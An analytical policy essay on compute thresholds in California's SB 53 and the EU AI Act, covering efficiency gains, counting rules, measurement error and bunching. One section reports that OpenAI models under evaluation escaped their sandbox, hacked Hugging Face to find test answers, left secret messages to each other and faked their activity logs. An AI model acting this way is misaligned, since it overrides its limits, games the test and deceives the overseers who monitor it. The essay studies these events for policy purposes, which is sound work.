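| Tenfold | 8% |
| Hundredfold | 0.2% |
| Thousandfold | 0.001% |

The standard deviation is made up, but it isn't unreasonably large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as many operations as the main run. Two models with almost the same total compute can therefore differ in capability as much as if one had used ten times the compute of the other.

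So Hooker is right about the models nearest the threshold, and Heim and Koessler are right about nearly all the rest. Which point matters more depends on how much compute was used to train the dangerous models. If they are all far above the threshold, a poor ranking near it does little harm, but if many are close to it, the threshold will sort them almost at random.

### Better methods and the models of 2026

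Hooker's claim that the relationship changes quickly rests largely on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a training method needs to reach a given ability. In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. The halving time could plausibly have been anywhere from five to fourteen months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used test scores instead of prediction error, later found a somewhat faster rate.

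The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has kept halving every eight months since then, matching a model that took 10^26 operations then would take about 3.7×10^24 in December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. The figure would be about 1.5×10^25 with a halving time of fourteen months and about 5×10^23 with one of five months. This calculation extends a past trend to larger models and later years, so it is only a guide to how much the capability reachable below a fixed threshold could have grown.

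Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also distinguish these gains from evasion, since developers adopt better methods to build better models, regardless of the law. Another possible reply is that the leading developers also use the new methods, and with more compute than anyone else, so the most capable models would stay above the threshold even as older abilities required less compute.

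Evidence from Anthropic weakens that second reply. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, wrote in a public post that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, but California's statute would not count them as frontier models.

SB 53's duties to publish model reports and report incidents therefore don't apply to these models. Under the statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models. A company that has trained at least one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, and if it is large enough, it must still maintain a risk framework. A company that kept every model below the threshold would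 have no duties under SB 53.

McCandlish's post doesn't give training compute totals for individual models, and Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders can't tell how far California would have had to lower its threshold to cover the strongest models. If those models took 9×10^25 operations, a slightly lower threshold would have covered them. If they took 10^25, California would have had to cut the threshold tenfold, which would also have brought in many weaker models from other companies.

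The statement still casts doubt on the claim that compute ranks leading models well. Grok 3, from early 2025, counts as a frontier model under SB 53. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 would presumably be more capable than Grok 3 in at least some important respects, yet it could fall outside the definition.

Meanwhile, the number of models above each threshold has grown. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and it projects similar growth above 10^26. These counts rely on outside estimates for companies that don't publish their training compute. They suggest that the European threshold increasingly covers ordinary models, while McCandlish's post suggests that the American one misses some exceptional ones. Both errors can grow at once because compute is getting cheaper and methods are improving.

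### Ability that training compute does not count

Some sources of ability add little or nothing to a model's total training compute. Ansari repeats a list by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or let a model compute for much longer when people use it.

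The last of these needs no extra training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. For someone with a single important target, even a hundred attempts take very little compute compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4×10^17 operations to make 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3×10^24 operations, about 45 million times as many.

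Ansari suggests that an ability that normally needs 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 in a system that computes heavily when people use it. These figures are illustrative, and the reduction surely varies by task. Repeated attempts, for instance, help most when the user can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a password that opens an account.

Software around the model adds ability too. A model that can only answer questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, gives it a memory and lets it work through a task in a loop. That person may have no connection with the developer, the only one with duties under a compute threshold.

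Defenders of thresholds can answer that a stronger model usually gets more out of the same tools and the same number of attempts, so training compute is still some indication of what a system could do. Even Ansari, whose paper is about the shortcomings of training thresholds, keeps them to find models that may be highly capable. But because of the objection, low training compute cannot be treated as evidence that a model is safe in every use.

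Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers, often with the reasoning written out. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters has already taken 3×10^24 operations to train. Training it further on 4 billion tokens of another model's answers takes 6 × (32×10^9) × (4×10^9), or about 7.7×10^20 operations. That adds less than 0.03 percent to the total, even if the answers demonstrate skills that took another company 10^26 operations to produce.

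Defenders of the threshold usually reply that the stronger model has to exist first. If that model was above the threshold, its developer had to assess it, and regulators had some warning of the abilities that smaller models would soon acquire. This is a fair defence of the threshold as a source of early information, but it does little to address the risks of the smaller model, whose developer may be a different company in a different country. The defence also fails if the stronger model was below the threshold, as most of Anthropic's recent models apparently were.

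General compute thresholds also miss specialised biological models, which take too little compute to reach them. Heim and Koessler think other rules should cover dangerous models of this kind, since their argument concerns only general-purpose ones. That is reasonable, but those rules still have to be written, and none of the three state laws has a biological threshold like the one in the revoked executive order.

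Lowering the general threshold wouldn't solve this, because a model trained only on genomes might not count as a foundation model under the state laws.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models worked in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials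 and other methods.

The attack involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. People have given different explanations, and the difference matters here. If the models were below 10^26 operations, this is a clear case of a compute threshold missing dangerous models. If the law failed for another reason, the incident says very little about compute. For the reporting duty to apply, two things had to be true:

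1. The incident involved a model above the compute threshold.
2. The incident was a "critical safety incident" as the statute defines it.

Most accounts place the failure in the second condition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the statute's four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known financial losses were limited.

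That leaves the category for models that deceive their own developer. It requires that the model use deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the incident show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have met each condition, but that it was far from clear they had met all three.

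Later findings strengthen the case that the models were deceptive. METR, a research group that investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. It would now be hard to argue that the models had used every available means to finish a task without concealing anything.

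The law's exemption for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking inside a closed environment. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the plan did not include an attack on a real company.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. A break-in that injures no one and does little financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties, even if it reveals skills that could contribute to them. Whether such a break-in meets the requirement is debatable, and a developer that would rather not report it can easily argue that it doesn't.

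State officials took that narrow reading, or one close to it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local connects that threshold to the limited kinds of incident the law covers, rather than to compute. A spokesperson for the same office later said that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

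McCandlish's December post gives the other explanation, paraphrasing California's November report on AI safety as saying that the models fell below the compute threshold. The state's recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, so they would address either problem. The Assembly committee's paper doesn't give the total training compute for either model.

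SB 53's reporting duty does not depend on whether a model has been released, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was public by the time of the August hearing. Some coverage nevertheless suggests that the law did not cover the models because OpenAI had not released them. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

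A model's stage of development could matter in one way. The California Department of Technology's website defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through training might not count until its total passes that number. OpenAI's proposal would close this gap. It would also require developers to report conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

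The definition of a reportable incident is the best-supported explanation. Even if both models had used ten times the threshold amount of training compute, OpenAI could still have argued that it had nothing to report. The models may also have been below the 10^26 threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without their training totals.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. If he is right, California could have learned of the attack under a law with the same compute threshold but broader duties.

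### Errors that a different number could fix

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". The expert report he then commissioned also raised the concern that such a law could cover large models that don't need scrutiny. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's summary of the report, a small model that helps people write malware would deserve scrutiny, while a larger one that a company uses only to analyse its own business data might not.

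Changing the threshold can correct some of these errors. If better methods make it possible to train a model with a dangerous ability using 5×10^25 operations, a threshold of 4×10^25 would cover such models. If dozens of ordinary models have passed 10^25 operations and tests show that they are harmless, a higher European threshold would no longer cover them. The first correction lowers a threshold and the second raises one, and each would need repeating as methods and prices changed.

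Changing the threshold cannot correct errors in how training compute ranks models by danger. If a harmless model took more compute to train than a dangerous one, any threshold low enough to cover the dangerous model also covers the harmless one.

| Failure | Type of error | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods bring a dangerous ability below the line | Missed | A lower number, until methods improve again |
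| Ordinary models cross the line as compute gets cheaper | Caught needlessly | A higher number |
| An inefficient model is above the line and a more capable one is below it | Either or both | Tests of ability |
| A small model becomes dangerous with heavy computation in use | Missed | Tests that allow for that computation, or rules on use |
| A small model learns from a stronger model's answers | Missed | Tests of ability |
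| A specialised biological model has dangerous skills | Missed | A separate rule for biology |
| A large model does only harmless work | Caught needlessly | A rule that considers use |

Whether the remaining errors justify giving up compute depends on what would replace it. A law that relied on tests alone would have to specify who must run them. Requiring every developer to do so would make thousands of small companies test models that almost certainly can't do serious harm. Limiting the requirement to developers of models that might be dangerous would take some simple way to identify those models first, which brings back compute or something like it. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute to select models early and tests or user numbers to find those it misses.

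Rules on use face other obstacles. A company that rents out chips for training has a few large customers who run very long jobs, whereas a company that serves a model handles a huge number of small requests, many from other software. Monitoring those requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting training operations does. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern computation at the time of use and found that companies already sell or run the basic technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself, and many become less effective once anyone can download a model and run it on their own hardware.

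## How the operations are counted

A law that uses training compute as a first filter also needs rules for adding it up. The statutory threshold is exact to a single operation, but regulators can sort models that precisely only if everyone agrees which operations belong in the total. In producing a model, a developer may generate its own training data, abandon several runs, merge two models or build on an older one, and someone has to decide how much of this work counts. Those decisions add further fiat boundaries to the one in the statute, and some of them can change a model's total tenfold.

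### What belongs in the total

California's rule, which New York and Illinois share, counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The rule, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, does not mention failed runs, merged models or the generation of training data, so developers have to judge whether these count.

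The EU has more detailed rules. The AI Act's preamble includes in the total the compute used for any method meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exclusions that the Commission says it may change. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

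| Work | California's SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Yes, including samples the developer throws away, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Not mentioned | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into the final one | Only the original run of an earlier model | Yes |
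| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Not mentioned | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | Not mentioned | No |

The guidelines count discarded samples, which can add substantially to the total. In the distillation example above, a model that had taken 3×10^24 operations learned from 4 billion tokens of another model's answers. If that other model has a trillion active parameters, generating the tokens takes about 8×10^21 operations, less than 0.3 percent of the earlier total. If the developer generates 100 answers for every one it keeps, all 100 count, and the figure rises to 8×10^23, more than a quarter of the earlier total.

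Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), a group of outside experts, had advised the Commission differently in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They recommended leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, because developers can use it to train many different models and auditors can rarely tell which model wrote it. They would count the generation of data that depends on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while training the network on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since a model has to write an answer before anyone can reward it.

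The disagreement is even larger for merged models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, combined into a mixture of experts (a model that sends each token to only a few of its component networks). They suggest counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. The Commission's guidelines appear to require the sum, 10^26. The two counts differ by a factor of ten, as do the European and American thresholds.

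The Commission uses two definitions of training compute in the same document, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The provider counts only the compute that directly updated the parameters when checking the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language, images or video as general-purpose.

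Any exclusion gives developers a reason to arrange work so that it falls outside the count, and new training methods appear faster than officials can list them. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting everything by default and exempting specific items, and the Commission's general rule is similar. But an inclusive count also covers work that adds little to a model's ability, and developers might avoid useful techniques, such as merging, because they raise the total.

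### Models that someone else began

Many companies modify models that other developers have released. As a guide, the Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for that category.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 operations, so a company modifying it would become a provider after using about a third as many, or 1.3×10^25. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. That company would therefore become a provider after about a quarter as many operations as one that knew Llama's total.

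A recent model shows how much additional training a modifier can do while staying below the one-third threshold. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open Chinese model, for legal, tax and news work. This took an estimated 4.6×10^23 operations. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. If its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, the original training took about 3.7×10^24 operations. The additional training would then be about an eighth of the original, well below a third.

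Yet the model's average score on the team's tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many of those tests cover the professional work the team trained it for, so the average probably overstates the general improvement. Even so, the one-third rule counts the compute a modifier used, which can be a poor guide to how much the model changed.

California has no comparable rule. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the law, notes that a substantially modified frontier model needs a new transparency report, but that the law is unclear about modifications by an unaffiliated company. The statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another's model is presumably not one. The modified model could still count as a frontier model, because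 its compute total includes the original training run, and it would then be unclear who, if anyone, has to report on it.

### Counting from the design and from the hardware

Once a developer knows which work to include, it can estimate the total in two ways. The architecture-based method multiplies the operations needed for each token by the number of tokens, as in C ≈ 6ND, and lets the developer separate one stage from another. Its simplifications usually make little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 operations from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation that allowed for the length of the training texts.

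The 6ND formula needs adjusting for some kinds of training. A parameter that the developer holds fixed during fine-tuning takes about four operations per token instead of six. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate many answers and another model may score them, and the formula counts neither step. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, warns that neither the total number of parameters nor the number in use is enough to count the operations.

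The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Chen and colleagues used this method for every stage of their project. The smallest was a trial on eight Nvidia B200 chips that lasted 900 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.25×10^15 operations per second, and the team assumed that the chips reached 30 percent of it:

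8 × 900 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.30 = 4.86×10^18

The first three inputs come from purchase records, clocks and data sheets. The fourth is harder to establish because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips to finish, and how much depends on the model, the software and the stage of training. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a measured figure of 21 percent for steady training and an average of 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts are included. Applying the 21 percent figure to the whole run would overstate the total by about a sixth.

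For the larger Thomson model, Chen and colleagues replaced the flat 30 percent with separate figures for each stage, taken from measurements on a smaller model.

| Stage | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|
| Further training on text | 85% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 56% |

The resulting total was about 2.2 times what a uniform 30 percent would have given for the same chips and running time. Most of the increase came from the 85 percent figure, which is far above the usual range. That figure may be the share of time the chips were busy, and a busy chip can still run well below its peak speed. If so, the higher total is less accurate than the one based on 30 percent.

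The architecture-based method could test this. At 85 percent, the first stage took 2.5×10^23 operations, which implies about 2.5 trillion tokens for a model with 17 billion active parameters. The team could check its records to see whether it used that many, but the paper gives only the formula for this check, not the result. The model's legal position is the same either way, because even chips running at full speed throughout would have performed only 7.1×10^23 operations, far below the European threshold.

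Reinforcement learning also complicates the hardware count. *ThunderSync* reports a utilisation figure that covers only the chips updating the model. Time spent generating and scoring answers lowers the figure, but the figure excludes the operations used for that work, so putting it into the formula would miss them. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by separately counting the 32 chips that scored answers, which accounted for about 6 percent of their total.

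### Number formats

A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. Halving the number of bits typically doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this rule because, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits does only marginally better than one trained in 16. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore reach 10^25 operations on the same chips in about half the time and at about half the cost.

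In the hardware formula, the peak speed and the share of peak must refer to the same number format. A developer that measures its share of the 8-bit peak but multiplies it by the 16-bit peak will report half the true total. Many training runs mix formats. When a developer can't separate the operations by format, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format in use, which errs on the high side.

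The laws also differ in the type of arithmetic they cover. The American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's Act mentions only floating-point ones. This rarely makes a difference today because almost all large models use floating-point arithmetic, but some experimental designs replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues estimate that the six in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. But they converted energy savings into operation savings to get that figure, and an addition is still one operation however little energy it uses. A regulator that accepted the conversion would get a total almost 40 times lower than one that counted each addition.

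### A factor of two near the line

Errors of this size are harmless for most models, which are far from any threshold. They can matter for a model closer to one, such as a model whose provider estimates its training compute at 7×10^24 operations, below the European threshold of 10^25.

| If the true total is | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 7.0×10^24 | No |
| 30 percent higher | 9.1×10^24 | No |
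| Twice as high | 1.4×10^25 | Yes |
| 2.2 times as high | 1.5×10^25 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier work had found differences of up to a factor of two. They proposed that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

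The choice of average can determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold. If one method gives 7×10^24 operations and the other gives 1.4×10^25, the geometric mean is 9.9×10^24, just below the threshold, but the ordinary average is 1.05×10^25, just above it. The study recommends the geometric mean in its main text but the harmonic mean, which would give 9.3×10^24, in its annex.

The Commission lets a provider use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions, and does not require two estimates. If a provider reports 7×10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 4.9×10^24 to 9.1×10^24, which is all below the threshold. But with this margin, if the estimate is between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

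Providers also report their totals to only two significant figures, so a model with a reported total of 1.0×10^25 could be slightly below or above the threshold.

The Commission handles part of this uncertainty by requiring providers to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Those who expect to stay below it must keep tracking their compute while they develop the model.

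A 30 percent error probably does the public little harm, for the same reason that rounding a well-placed threshold does little harm. Consistent errors are more serious, because if every provider undercounted by half, the effect would be the same as doubling the threshold. Providers also have an incentive to undercount, and a margin based on their own best judgement does little to stop them.

### Who can check a declared total

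For now, regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of verifying a reported total or confirming that a developer had disclosed all its training runs. California's legislature told the Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions every year, to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

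The Commission can demand documents with details such as the number of chips, the length of the run, the number of parameters and the energy used. It can then calculate the total number of operations in several ways and check whether the results match. Erben and colleagues think this is practical but weak. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only an implausible gap, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence of a false report. The provider also supplies all the inputs, and could make false ones consistent if it were careful.

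Cloud companies' billing records provide a more independent check. They contain every part of the hardware formula except the share of peak speed the chips reached. If that share is between 20 and 60 percent, the highest plausible total is three times the lowest. The Commission could therefore use the records to catch a developer that declares a tenth of its compute, but not one that declares 9×10^24 operations when it used 1.2×10^25. Each company's records also cover only the chips it rents out, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation to see the records.

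Regulators could also work backwards from test scores and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Erben and colleagues recommend this as one check among several. It could cast suspicion on honest developers, since a model may do well because it was trained efficiently. Anthropic's 2026 models, some of which apparently advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, might have prompted such an investigation. Protecting whistleblowers is less precise but may be more useful, because employees know which training runs took place.

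Other methods detect large training runs without measuring them closely. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to hide it. Electricity meters can show that a data centre is running a heavy workload, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

The most direct solution would be a tamper-proof meter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but its engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even then, a meter would record only how many operations a chip performed, so someone would still have to decide which of them went into the finished model and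 which belonged to a failed experiment.

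## What a sharp threshold does to developers near it, and how laws soften it

A developer that expects a model's training compute to land slightly above a threshold can train it a little less and avoid the duties altogether. Economists have measured similar behavior among French employers and American banks. Legislators can weaken this incentive in several ways, but most of these make it harder for a developer to know in advance which rules will apply.

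### Notches and bunching

A notch is a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in cost or duty. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a bank that grows from $10 billion to $10.1 billion in assets and faces new supervision, price controls and fixed costs.

Suppose that the duties above 10^26 operations cost a developer $5 million per model, and that without them it would train a model with 1.26×10^26 operations. After chip costs, the last 0.26×10^26 operations would add $3 million to its profit. Crossing the threshold would leave it $2 million worse off, so it stops at 10^26.

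A developer that wants a much larger model will cross anyway, because stopping would cost it too much. Suppose that the profit a developer gives up grows with the square of d, the number of orders of magnitude by which it falls short of the compute it wants:

Profit forgone = 300d² million dollars

With d = 0.1, this gives the $3 million in the example. If the duties cost K million dollars, the developer stops at the threshold when d is less than √(K/300).

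| Cost of the duties | Developers stop at 10^26 if they would have used up to |
|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 1.04×10^26 |
| $5 million | 1.35×10^26 |
| $20 million | 1.81×10^26 |
| $100 million | 3.8×10^26 |

If the duties cost $5 million, every developer that would otherwise have used between 10^26 and 1.35×10^26 operations stops at 10^26. Models would cluster at the threshold, which economists call bunching, and leave a gap just above it. Light duties like California's should cause little bunching, though the cost of such duties is disputed, as in the debate over a federal threshold of 10^25.

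A developer that bunches just below the threshold gives up some profit, and the public loses the benefit of the duties even though the model is barely less capable. A developer can also stay under the threshold without training less, by undercounting compute or by moving work into activities that the law does not count. Both are ways of gaming the rule, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warned that gaming could replace efforts to reduce risk.

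### French firms with 49 employees

French employers that reach 50 workers must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these rules from tax records covering all French firms between 1995 and 2007.

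In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. The French records showed a spike at 49 workers and a dip that lasted until about 59. Beyond the dip, there were fewer firms of every size than the pattern among smaller firms predicted. Firms with 49 workers were also more likely to stay the same size than firms with 47. A year later, 12 percent of them had exactly 49 workers again, while 4 percent of the firms with 47 had exactly 47 again.

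Garicano and colleagues used these distortions to estimate that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The jump in cost at the fiftieth worker was small, about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay, or roughly €6,700. They estimated that the whole economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP. The loss would have been 1.3 percent with fully flexible wages, but French wages could not fall far enough to offset the burden, so unemployment rose instead.

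These figures depend on what causes the spike, and *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation, which is that employers declared fewer workers than they had. The headcounts in the tax records came from the employers. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's size from its employees' payroll records, the spike disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few workers rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold, and firms with 51 or 52 workers were especially likely to declare 49.

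Firms risked little by under-reporting their headcount on the tax form, because it did not affect their taxes and inspectors paid little attention to it. But the declared headcount was often the only public figure for a firm's size, so unions looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the true headcount passed 49.

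Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, since employers who lied to the authorities risked heavy fines and prison. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms. But innocent mistakes would not become more common exactly at 50 workers. The spike is therefore good evidence that employers wanted to avoid the duties, but not that they stopped hiring. The estimate of 3.4 percent is also doubtful, because it assumes that firms above the threshold obeyed the rules.

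AI developers could respond in the same way. Under the European Commission's 30 percent margin of error, a provider whose true total was 1.2×10^25 could report 9.3×10^24.

### American banks below $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, tied many duties to a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank came under a new consumer-protection agency and a cap on debit-card fees, and had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe downturn. At $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for its own failure.

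*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found that unusually many banks had assets just below these two thresholds after 2010, but not before. It found no excess at round numbers where no duties began, such as $20 billion and $40 billion, so a general preference for round numbers cannot explain the bunching.

From the number of banks that held back, they then estimated that the rules cost a bank 0.41 percent of yearly profits at the $10 billion line and another 0.11 percent at the $50 billion line. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total was $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. Regulators can use bunching to check companies' claims about what a rule costs.

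Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and a year later regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with a set of thresholds starting at $100 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared the years before and after the change. Before the change, about three quarters of the bank sizes recorded between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, compared with the half expected from an even spread. Afterwards, the bunching below $50 billion shrank, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. This is strong evidence that the old threshold had kept some banks from growing.

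### A test that nobody has run on AI models

Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The nearest evidence, GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, concerns release dates. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented releases, but its data ended before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It also could not have detected bunching, because a developer that trains less to stay under the threshold has no reason to delay its release.

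There is too little public data on AI models to test convincingly whether they cluster just below a threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Its projections of how many models will cross each threshold are based only on notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. If developers trained 20 models for every tenfold range of compute, about two would normally fall in the tenth of an order of magnitude just below a threshold. Four would be double the expected number, but chance alone would produce four or more about 14 percent of the time.

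Errors in the estimates make bunching even harder to detect. In a simulation of the French threshold, Garicano and colleagues found that bunching became almost impossible to see once measured firm sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.65. An outside estimate of a model's compute can easily be wrong by that much.

A good test would need developers' own training-compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold, from before and after the law took effect, and a comparison with compute levels that trigger no duties, such as 5×10^25. It would also need independent records, such as cloud companies' bills, to show whether developers used less compute or only reported less. The Commission receives notifications only from providers that reach the threshold or expect to, so it would have to ask providers just below it for their totals.

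Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is not evidence of bunching just below the threshold, because the models could be anywhere below it and developers have good reasons to save compute even where no law applies.

### A presumption the provider can contest

The EU's 10^25 threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows automatically from a fact unless evidence overturns it. A provider can submit its objections along with its notification that a model meets the condition. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but presents no systemic risk.

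*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. As those models improve, it becomes easier to show that a model trained with just over 10^25 operations lacks such capabilities. The presumption can therefore correct one failure of an ageing threshold, that it catches ordinary models.

The right to object also weakens the incentive to bunch below the threshold. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of persuading the Commission and would spend $0.5 million preparing its case. Its expected cost falls from $5 million to 0.4 × 5 + 0.5, or $2.5 million. That is less than the $3 million it would gain from the extra compute, so it trains the model it wanted. This works only if the Commission decides before the developer spends the money on compliance.

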